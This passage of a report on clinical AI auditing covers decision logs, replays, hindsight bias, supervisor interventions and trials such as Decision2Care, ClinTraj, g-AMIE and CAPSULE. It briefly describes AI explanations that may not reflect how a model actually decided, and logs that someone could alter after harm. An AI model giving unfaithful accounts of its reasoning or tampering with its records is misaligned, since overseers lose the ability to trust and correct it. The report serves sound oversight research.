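A model trained on data has no rule like Rule 184 to display. Decision2Care, by Bao and colleagues, instead divides the work-up into small questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and stores the model's probability for every answer. For some questions, the model chooses from a list, such as the possible next steps, and the probabilities add up to one. For others, it judges whether a statement is true, such as whether the patient needs a particular blood test now.

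A separate program, the controller, applies fixed rules to these probabilities. It takes the most probable next step, and it orders a blood test if the probability is at least 0.5. It adds the result to the patient's file, and the model answers a new round of questions. When the final diagnosis becomes the most probable step, the model works down the standard tree of diagnosis codes, from broad chapters to a single code. An average case takes 233 questions. The log includes the patient's file as it stood at each step, so a reviewer can ask the model any of these questions again.

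The researchers tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, a later version of the language-model agent MIRA, running on three models.

| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case | Cost of all 546 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
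| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Decision2Care was only as accurate as the weakest of the three agents, but an auditor can rerun it in seconds for a fraction of a cent.

The researchers tested which information the diagnoses depended on by deleting one source from each patient's finished file and asking for the diagnosis again. Deleting the CT report lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points among the 303 patients who had one. Deleting the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

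The clearest result was for pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas), which doctors diagnose partly from two blood enzymes, lipase and amylase. Deleting those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points among the 37 pancreatitis patients who had them, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Deleting any other source made no difference. This is good evidence that the model used the right tests for that disease.

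The controller did not use the disease probabilities in the embolism case. The researchers obtained them separately, by asking the model an extra question about the saved file from each step. The controller ordered the chest scan because imaging, and then a chest CT, were the most probable answers to questions about what to do next. A reviewer who sees embolism at 0.45 and then the scan will probably assume that the suspicion led to the scan. It may have, since the same model answered both sets of questions from the same file, but the probabilities alone don't establish this.

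### Four confident errors

After each work-up, the model also gave the probability that its diagnosis was correct. In one run, this confidence was at least 0.70 in 269 of the 546 cases, and 265 of those diagnoses were right. If clinicians had reviewed all the other cases, they would have seen 67 of the 71 errors. The remaining four would have passed without review:

- The patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the system diagnosed acute cholecystitis.
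- The patient had cholecystitis, and the system diagnosed gallstones without cholecystitis.
- The patient had cholecystitis, and the system diagnosed a blocked bile duct.
- The patient had cholecystitis, and the system diagnosed bleeding into the abdomen.

In each of the four cases, the log showed that the system's confidence jumped from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. When the researchers deleted that report and asked again, the system gave the correct diagnosis in three of them.

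The exception was the patient with pancreatitis. The ultrasound report had described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system adopted this as its diagnosis. It had also stopped too early, because it never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. Adding the patient's lipase result to the file did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

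The case of abdominal bleeding was arguably not a medical error. The CT scan was from the day after surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder, and it showed a collection of blood. The researchers scored the system against the hospital's recorded main diagnosis, which was the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

Deleting a report helps to locate an error, but leaving out imaging reports is not a fix, because the system would be much less accurate without them. The reviewer still has to read the report to find out whether it was misleading or the model misread it. Bao and colleagues think a clinician would have weighed the ultrasound report against the history, the examination and the blood tests.

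Decision2Care's record also contains no medical arguments, which makes errors harder to fix. An expert using TEIRESIAS learns which rule to correct or add, whereas a reviewer of Decision2Care finds a report and a jump in probability. The developers still have to work out whether to retrain the model, change a threshold or require another test.

The study was retrospective, so no clinician used the record while treating a patient. The system had access only to results of tests the hospital had done. A report existed for 72% of its CT requests, 63% of its ultrasound requests and 15% of its MRI requests. The missing reports make it harder to judge whether the system stopped too early.

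### What to keep

Whatever logging the law requires, a reviewer looking for the source of an error needs these items for each step:

- the inputs as the system saw them, including which values were missing, since somebody may later correct the patient's chart;
- the time of each event, the time its result became available and the time the system used it;
- the versions of the model, its settings and instructions, and any rules or guidelines it applied;
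- all the options, including the rejected ones;
- the arguments or probabilities for each option;
- the rule that turned them into a choice, with its threshold;
- the action the system requested, and what actually happened;
- what the supervisor saw, whether they accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation, and any reason they gave.

One of Decision2Care's drug orders shows why it helps to record the rejected options. The patient had appendicitis and a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but its allergy check flagged ceftriaxone. It then tried cefazolin, which the check also flagged, and settled on ciprofloxacin. A reviewer who saw only the final order might wonder why the patient did not get a more usual combination. With the log, the reviewer can trace the choice to the allergy entry, which could itself be wrong.

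*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software, recommends keeping observations separate from a model's interpretations of them. In a clinical decision log, "no lipase result on file" is an observation and "pancreatitis unlikely" is an interpretation. If the log mixes them, a reviewer may mistake the model's interpretation for a fact about the patient.

The record also has to be trustworthy, because people may want to change it after a patient comes to harm. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for hospital tasks such as arranging a patient's transfer to a nursing home. Before the system proposes an action, the software computes a hash of the information available, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the information. Each entry in the log also contains the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash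 no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

The chain makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot, on its own, stop someone with enough access from cutting it short. They have tried the design on past records but not in live care.

### Why a replay may not match

A replay runs a recorded decision again, either unchanged or with one item altered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that this differs from asking a model afterwards to explain its choice, and that the explanation may not reflect how the model made that choice.

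Replaying an unchanged case can give a different result, because many models do not always answer the same question the same way. Bao and colleagues measured this variation in treatment decisions by repeating the same questions about the same files. The probabilities moved by 0.012 on average, but 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat, or about 2%, crossed the 0.5 threshold. If a reviewer deletes a finding and the treatment changes, the cause may therefore be chance. Repeating the unchanged case several times shows how much variation to expect.

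The model may also have changed since the original decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, warns that vendors update the models they host without notice, so a company may not be running the version it approved. Logging the version helps only if its name reliably identifies the model. The software in *LeakBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build clinical prediction models, logs both the model it requested and the name the provider returned. Comparing them reveals a substitution if the names differ, but not if the provider changed the model and kept its name.

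A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the model. Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care with two alternative models on a single small computer, and accuracy was about the same. When they replaced version 1.13 of the original model with version 1.14, accuracy went from 86.5% to 85.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But even if average accuracy is stable, the two versions could give the same patient different diagnoses.

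When a reviewer removes an item and replays the decision, redundant evidence can hide the item's influence. The outcome also depends on when the reviewer removes the item. Deleting a lipase result from a finished file shows whether the diagnosis depended on it. If the lipase result had been missing from the start, the system might have ordered a scan and reached the same diagnosis, but only a rerun of the whole work-up would reveal that.

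*AI Agent Observability in Finance* suggests that auditors routinely replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match the originals and why any differ. A hospital that did this before an error occurred would know how far to trust a replay when investigating one.

### Hindsight

Reviewers usually know how the case ended, and this changes how they judge it. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that people who know the correct diagnosis overestimate how likely it looked at the time.

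In an experiment described in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored trainees' diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which described a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the trainee's reasoning was the same.

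Hindsight also affects what reviewers think went wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to look for cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too soon, in eight cases each. The physicians reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present, so the label a reviewer gives an error may depend more on the reviewer than on the case.

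A longer record does not necessarily help. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* suggests that extra information may worsen hindsight bias, because reviewers can search it for signs of the bad outcome, such as small changes on a heart tracing that meant little at the time.

A better approach is to hide the outcome and go through the record in order. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) does this when testing AI systems on old cases, giving them only the information that could have been known on each day. Bao and colleagues did something similar with Decision2Care's predictions of whether patients would die. Without knowing the outcomes, three intensive-care doctors made their own predictions for 72 patients and then reviewed the system's. The researchers had deliberately included many failures, and 33 of the system's 72 predictions for the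 next 90 days were wrong, but the doctors rated its predictions as at least defensible in 84% of their reviews. In 20 of the 33 failures, at least two of the three doctors had also been wrong. Reviewers who knew the outcomes might well have blamed the system for many of these.

The stored probabilities provide another check on hindsight. In the embolism case, a committee might feel that the diagnosis was obvious from the start, but the record shows that the system gave it a probability of 0.05 before any tests. The committee still has to judge, from the history alone, whether 0.05 was reasonable. The first guess of cholecystitis was a mistake regardless of how the case ended.

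### From single errors to recurring faults

Tracing one error does not show whether it will happen again. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, distinguish an error, which may occur only once, from a failure mode, a tendency to fail under particular conditions. They also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the system is likely to go wrong later.

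The audit has five stages. The auditors first define what the system is for and what harm it could do. Next, they map how it fits into patients' care and where it might fail, and rank the possible failures by how severe and frequent they would be, and sometimes by how hard they are to detect. They then collect the data, the model's documentation and the results of earlier tests. In the fourth stage they test the system, and in the fifth they decide what to do about the faults.

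For example, a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays had an overall error rate of 2.5%. Auditors who reviewed its mistakes noticed a surprising number of patients with abnormal bones or joints, caused by conditions such as Paget's disease, which deforms bone. They then labelled all the patients with such abnormalities, including those the system had got right, and found an error rate of 50% among them. Any one of these mistakes, seen alone, could have passed for a difficult case. The auditors needed the successes as well as the errors to calculate this rate, so a hospital that records only errors cannot do this kind of audit.

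Auditors can also choose the groups in advance. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 among patients with a chest drain (the treatment for a collapsed lung) and 0.77 among the others. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, and it performed worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Small groups can produce such differences by chance, so Liu and colleagues recommend confirming them in a larger sample.

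Stored options can narrow the search further, as in Decision2Care. Across five runs, the system made 144 errors in patients with cholecystitis, and in 103 of them it diagnosed gallstones without cholecystitis. The correct disease was among its top five possibilities in 139 of the 144, so it was rarely missing from the list. When the researchers replaced the model but kept the same questions and rules, accuracy for cholecystitis rose from 78% to 81% with one model and 88% with another. This suggests that the original model's judgement, rather than the list of options or the controller, caused many of the errors.

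Without such records, auditors have to infer causes from the output. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* reports an audit of 253 wrong answers to Spanish medical and other health exams. A language model read the explanations and attributed 99 errors to gaps in knowledge, 68 to faulty reasoning and 13 to misreading the case. No clinician checked these labels, and a second language model agreed with them only moderately. Even a careful reader could assign the wrong cause if the explanations are unfaithful.

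*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* instead had a radiologist read 100 chest X-ray reports written by an AI model. The radiologist found recurring faults, such as placing a finding on the wrong side of the body or reversing a "no". These faults are worth testing for, but the categories are provisional because only one person read the reports.

Some faults become visible only after months of use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical health system that introduces an AI tool for writing clinical notes. Several months later, its safety office notices a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results were followed up late. If the records include software versions and clinicians' edits, the office can check whether the delays began with an update, and whether the tool left the follow-up out of a note or a clinician deleted it.

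Other faults never produce a noticeable cluster. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while its vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The paper also cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, whose risk estimates became inaccurate before their ability to rank patients declined. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the change, but comparing the stored probabilities with patients' outcomes could have revealed it.

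## How can a supervisor use the report to stop or correct a decision?

A replay helps after something has gone wrong. While a decision is still open, the supervisor can change it in several ways, each requiring different information from the system.

| Intervention | Example | What the report must show |
|---|---|---|
| Add an option | A doctor adds pulmonary embolism to a list of abdominal diseases | Every option on the list, and any symptom that none of them explains |
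| Correct a fact | The patient no longer has a gallbladder | Each fact with its source and date, and the arguments that use it |
| Reject an argument | Weight loss is poor evidence of cancer in a patient on a diet | The argument's grounds, and the ranking without it |
| Ask for a test | Measure lipase before settling on cholecystitis | What is unknown, and which results would change the choice |
| Veto an action | Do not give this antibiotic to a patient with an allergy to it | The exact order, when it takes effect, and the alternatives |
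| Withdraw the system | Stop using a fracture detector after a run of misses | Results across many patients, the software version, and the decisions still pending |

When a supervisor corrects a fact in a program that counts explicit arguments, the program automatically rechecks every condition that refers to that fact and updates the result. The screen should then show what changed, since one fact may support several arguments. A language-model agent receives the correction as more text and might not revise every conclusion that depended on the old fact.

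The supervisor's correction may also be wrong. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), language models given a clinician's faulty reasoning made worse diagnoses and repeated the clinician's harmful suggestions. If such a system agrees with a supervisor after being corrected, its agreement is therefore not an independent second opinion.

When a supervisor vetoes a drug, the patient still needs treatment. A veto also works only on actions that the system proposes, so approving or rejecting each order will not alert the supervisor to a test that the system should have proposed but didn't.

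### Before every action, only when uncertain, or afterwards

Requiring approval before every action gives the supervisor the best chance of preventing harm, but it takes the most time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chat service in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. The number of available doctors limits how many patients such a service can handle.

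A cheaper arrangement sends only uncertain cases to a person. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes the questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Other systems use a confidence threshold and refer every case that falls below it. Reviewing a case is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × c × H > R

where p is the probability that the system is right, c is the chance that the reviewer would catch and fix an error, H is the harm an error would do, and R is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and the reviewer catches half of all errors. If an error does 20 units of harm, the supervisor should see every case with a confidence below 0.90. If it does 200 units, the threshold rises to 0.99. One threshold for every disease ignores this difference.

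The calculation also depends on p being accurate. One scan report can produce both a wrong diagnosis and high confidence in it, as with Decision2Care's four confident errors. A higher threshold would have caught those errors only by also sending more correct diagnoses for review. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety study of medical language models, warns that these models cannot reliably signal uncertainty. Confidence in a diagnosis also doesn't cover the rest of the plan, since a system can correctly diagnose a heart attack with high confidence and still leave out the aspirin.

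Reviewers can instead check a random sample of finished decisions, including confident ones. This comes too late for many of the patients in the sample, but it can reveal a recurring fault. If a fraction f of decisions is faulty, a sample of n contains at least one faulty decision with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Utah's physicians check prescription renewals for the first 250 patients. If there were one renewal per patient and 1 in 100 were wrong, those checks would have a 92% chance of including at least one error. If 1 in 1,000 were wrong, the chance would be only 22%. In either case, the physician would still have to recognise the error.

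Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that reviewing every output does not work at scale and may reduce safety, because people are bad at staying vigilant. They draw on more than 350,000 conversations between therapy patients and an AI coach. They recommend designing out known hazards, monitoring conversations as they happen and having clinicians evaluate the system continually. Three of the five authors work for the company behind the coach, Grow Therapy, which has an interest in not having to review every output.

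### Guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A physician reviews g-AMIE's proposals before the patient receives any advice. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors also took histories under the same restrictions, and the reviewing physicians did not know who or what had written each note.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but they were less satisfied than this rate suggests. Across all the groups, they thought 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit.

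Independent physicians judged that reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's notes failed to improve the quality of the diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and lowered it in 21.7%. There was little room for improvement, since g-AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios. But the physicians approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their usual objection was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

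Reviewers were consistently able to use the transcript to correct factual errors, such as invented or misremembered details. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated cholecystitis as less likely. Reviewers also shortened the notes, often by deleting g-AMIE's justification for its list of diagnoses. That makes a note quicker to read, but a later auditor would need the justification, so the system should keep the unedited version.

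Reviewing took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. To ask the patient even one missing question, they had to request a follow-up consultation.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every conversation live. The physician had to stop the conversation if anyone was in immediate danger, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm or the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment until they had reviewed all the data.

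No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. A hospital that counted only stops would miss these interventions.

The clinicians who later saw the patients were supposed to read the transcript or a summary first, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having no chance to. The study did not test g-AMIE's delayed sign-off with real patients. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a larger randomized study with the healthcare provider Included Health is ongoing.

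### ClinTraj: unsafe decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis

g-AMIE's reviewers saw a case once, when the history was complete. In a hospital, a system may make a new decision every day, and a supervisor who sees only the last one can miss a dangerous mistake. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* measures how often this could happen, using an audit procedure called ClinTraj.

The researchers replayed 300 cases in stages: 96 from the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the MIMIC-IV database of American hospital records, and 108 from ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases. At each stage, an AI system received the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, but never the real doctors' opinions or plans. It had to give its diagnoses and recommend tests, treatments and where the patient should go next. Seven systems worked through the Chinese cases, and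 four worked through the other two sets.

Every decision received separate ratings for validity and potential harm, based on the evidence available at that stage. Validity ran from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (a credible risk of death, permanent disability or similarly grave injury). A decision was rated by its worst part, which could be a required action the system had left out. A harm rating of 2 or 3 meant the decision was potentially unsafe. The scales need to be separate because a decision such as ordering an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but almost harmless.

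Of the Chinese hospital replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision, and 24.8% included an unacceptable one. The share with a potentially unsafe decision was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. Stronger models did better but still made such decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese replays, and 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision.

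In the Chinese cases, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action (42%), followed by settling on a conclusion too early (15%). For example, a system might name the right heart disease at discharge but fail to start an anti-clotting drug on the first day. A supervisor who only approves each proposed action would not catch this omission. The supervisor needs to see which urgent actions the system considered but did not recommend, and needs enough clinical knowledge to notice any it never considered.

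These were replays, so no patient received the care the systems chose. The study also gives no comparable figure for the doctors who treated the patients, and some of the doctors' decisions might have received poor ratings too.

### How reliable are ClinTraj's ratings?

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first rated every decision. Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated all the decisions in a sample of 300 replays, with three people scoring each one. The final rating was usually the median of the three scores, but three senior physicians settled wide disagreements. The percentages above come from these human ratings, weighted so that each replay in the sample represents similar ones outside it.

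The model classified 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the clinicians classified 23.5% that way. An audit that relied on the model alone would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

But the clinicians also disagreed with each other. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The senior physicians were co-authors who had helped to define the criteria. Everyone also knew the final diagnosis, which may have introduced hindsight bias, although they saw no other later evidence. The 95% interval for the 55.2% figure is 42.9% to 66.9%, but it covers only sampling error and does not account for how another group of clinicians might separate mild from moderate harm.

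### What happens after a correction?

The researchers also stopped replays at the first error and continued each one with different feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they gave it a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

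| Feedback | Original error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated hazard within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without explanation was hardly better than giving no feedback. The format of a correction made little difference, since the same content in ordinary prose removed 72.6% of errors. A reject button should therefore come with space for the supervisor to explain what is wrong and what to do instead.

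Removing the error often did not make the patient's care safe. Only 39.6% of the corrected replays fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and avoided a new hazard over two stages. One possible reason is that corrections go out of date. A supervisor might rightly tell the system on Monday to treat a suspected heart attack, and the system might keep treating it on Tuesday after new tests suggest a different diagnosis. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new hazards after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection, which leaves most of the new hazards unexplained.

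A language model, not a doctor, drafted the corrections from the evidence available at the time, the faulty decision and the rating model's description of the error. Clinicians considered 72% of the corrections valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. A doctor might write better corrections, or shorter and vaguer ones at the end of a shift. The drafting model may also have had an advantage, because the rating model had access to the final diagnosis and its description of the error could have revealed it. The researchers tried to prevent such leaks by screening the corrections against later evidence.

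Another weakness is that the clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. The pattern held in those 84 cases, where corrections removed the error 54 percentage points more often than bare rejections did, but also led to new hazards 11 percentage points more often.

After correcting a decision, a supervisor needs to check the revised plan. The system should display the whole plan, mark what changed, and keep the correction visible with its date and the reasons for it. If a new result contradicts those reasons, the system should prompt the supervisor to check whether the correction still applies.

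### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Supervisors also have to notice errors. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The figure comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers there, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently, could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o on the notes they had entered.

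A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. The panel classed 37 of these as major concerns. The clinical officer appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 consultations and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

"Adopted" may overstate the software's influence. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes, where the officer kept a mistake that the software should have caught. The study also had no comparison group, and the reviewers could not know what an officer planned but had not yet written down.

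The software's good advice often had no effect. In 362 consultations, the officer continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. The advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 consultations.

A later version checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert for serious problems. The clinician makes the decision and the software flags problems with it, which reverses the usual roles. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study, perhaps because clinicians learned to avoid the problems. Even so, a top-level warning that appears in about a third of visits is not very selective.

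*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed at similar rates with and without the software. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the software and found the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

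At least 484 of those unjustified responses must have come from officers who followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 ignored it. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" as options could record most of these responses as accepted. If an alert recommends a test, a drug and a referral, the record should show what happened to each recommendation.

### Reasons for overrides

Recorded reasons help developers decide what to fix. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three intensive-care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support for 20 patients. The advice matched the guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with it in only 65%. They found incorrect content in three explanations and missing clinical information in six. A hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed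 these faults.

Supervisors may also override suggestions that are not errors. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes nine primary care physicians who used an AI's suggestions selectively. Doctors with short appointments and limited resources concentrate on the most useful next steps and may leave other tests for a later visit. Those limits don't apply to a model, which can list every textbook test. Developers who treated a postponed test as a wrong suggestion might teach the system to omit tests that other patients need.

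A short menu of reasons for not following a recommendation could list a wrong fact, missing information, a faulty argument, an unavailable treatment, a postponed action and a patient's refusal as separate options, with space for a comment. The reasons should then go to someone who can act on them. They are evidence about the system but are not enough to determine whether it was wrong, as the Kenyan experts' verdicts on clinicians' responses show.

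### Approval without real review

Good proposals may not save much work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the text. They were accountable for the result and still had to check everything, so they did not report significant time savings.

A supervisor under pressure can save time by approving a decision without checking it, and a convincing report may make this more tempting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation but only 35% of wrong advice with one.

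A high approval rate can result from excellent proposals or careless supervisors, so it doesn't show whether supervisors are reviewing the proposals. The log can help if it records which evidence the supervisor opened and how long the case was on the screen. A supervisor who approves a proposal four seconds after a 20-page record appears can't have read the record, though a long delay doesn't prove that they did. A hospital could test its supervisors more directly by adding fictional cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many errors they catch. If they miss many, the hospital may need to give each supervisor fewer cases or restrict what the system is allowed to do.

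## What happened when clinicians were shown options and arguments?

*Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (Walton, Gierl and colleagues, 1997) tested a program that suggested drugs to GPs in Oxfordshire. It was one of the earliest experiments with computer-generated arguments, and many of the doctors never opened the arguments.

Each of the 42 GPs prescribed for 36 simulated patients based on real patients' notes. For a third of the patients, the screen showed an alphabetical list of drugs. For another third, it showed a short list with the program's first choice at the top. For the rest, it showed the same kind of short list, and the GP could see the program's reasons with a single keystroke. A typical reason was that a drug was generic and officially recommended, but relatively expensive. The table gives the median results.

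| What the GP could see | Cases where the GP ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | Prescribing score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list | 50% | 6.0 |
| Ranked short list | 36% | 6.8 |
| Ranked short list with reasons | 35% | 6.7 |

The ranked list improved prescribing, but adding the reasons made no significant difference. Seventeen of the 42 GPs did not look at any of the reasons, and only 5 of the 41 interviewed found them helpful.

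But the experiment gave the reasons little chance to be useful. The score measured how closely each prescription matched the treatments that a panel of five experts had agreed were best, and the program reproduced the panel's choices exactly. A GP who always took the top suggestion would have received the maximum score for the choice of drug. Because the program made no errors, the study can't show whether reasons help a doctor reject bad advice. The researchers also mistakenly gave the condition with reasons a different mix of cases from the other two, although they concluded that this had not biased the outcome.

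They also found that the program could not match the panel without knowing which drug a patient preferred and how well it had worked before. GPs' computer systems recorded neither.

### RAGs, CREDO and MATE

Fox, Patkar and colleagues describe CAPSULE as the first practical application of PROforma, the language for writing decisions as options with arguments (*PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, 2006). A later application, RAGs, helped GPs take a family history, assess a patient's genetic risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and explain that risk. Emery, Walton and colleagues tested RAGs on simulated cases (*Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, 2000).

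The GPs drew family trees and assessed risk more accurately when they used RAGs, and they made better decisions about what to do next. They preferred RAGs 91.7% of the time when comparing it with other software and with pencil and paper. But RAGs did several jobs at once, so the benefit could have come from its help with the family tree rather than from its arguments.

The CREDO project aimed to support the whole breast cancer pathway, which involves about 65 decisions. If each decision independently had even a 1% chance of error, only about half of patients (0.99⁶⁵) would receive care without a mistake. With a 5% chance of error, fewer than 4% would.

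CREDO's first trial covered four of these decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which images to take, which kind of biopsy to do, and whether to refer, follow up or discharge the patient. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, recruited 24 breast clinicians, most of them consultant surgeons. Each clinician made the four decisions for five simulated patients with the program's support and for another five without it.

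Both versions of the screen listed the options. The supported version also marked the recommended ones with green ticks and the others with red crosses, and it included the arguments and evidence.

The clinicians departed from the guidelines at least once for 60 of 120 patients without support and for 16 of 120 with it. The number of patients who could have been harmed by a departure, such as failing to repeat an inconclusive biopsy, fell from 16 to one. Before the trial, 6 of the 24 clinicians agreed that such support would benefit patients, and afterwards 16 did.

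The effect is large, but no group saw the ticks and crosses without the arguments, and a clinician could have got the same result by following the ticks alone. As in CAPSULE, the program's advice exactly matched the expert panel's, so following it was always correct by the study's standard. Patkar and colleagues called their results indicative, pending a full randomised trial.

MATE applied the method in hospital meetings where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. According to *Optimising the quality of multidisciplinary team meetings*, it recommends treatments for a particular patient from data such as diagnostic markers and tissue results. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes a trial of MATE in breast cancer meetings at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Colleagues in these meetings can already challenge each other's arguments,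 so the program has to add something the team would otherwise miss.

### Eight successes out of eight

By 2006, eight PROforma applications had been through trials with quantitative results, and Fox and colleagues report that all eight showed significant benefits. If each trial had been equally likely to succeed or fail, the chance of all eight succeeding would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

That calculation is evidence that the programs did something useful, provided that any unsuccessful trials were also published, but it is not evidence that the arguments were responsible. The 2006 overview describes the arguments in CAPSULE, one of the eight, and its improvement in prescribing, but omits that the reasons made no difference.

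Most of the trials measured clinicians' decisions, usually by comparing them with a guideline or protocol. For example, LISA advised on drug doses for children with leukaemia. On past cases, clinicians deviated from the treatment protocol 37% of the time without LISA and never with it. The main exception was Retrogram, which interpreted genetic test results to help choose drugs for people with HIV. Its trial measured an effect on patients, the amount of virus in their blood. Fox and colleagues report that many more patients reached the target level when their doctors had Retrogram's advice.

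Other groups had less success with systems of this kind. Fox and colleagues grouped the systems in a review of 100 trials by function. Of the 41 that gave alerts or reminders, 30 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 7 that helped to frame and make a decision. The researchers attributed the difference to inexperience with a harder kind of software, though seven trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

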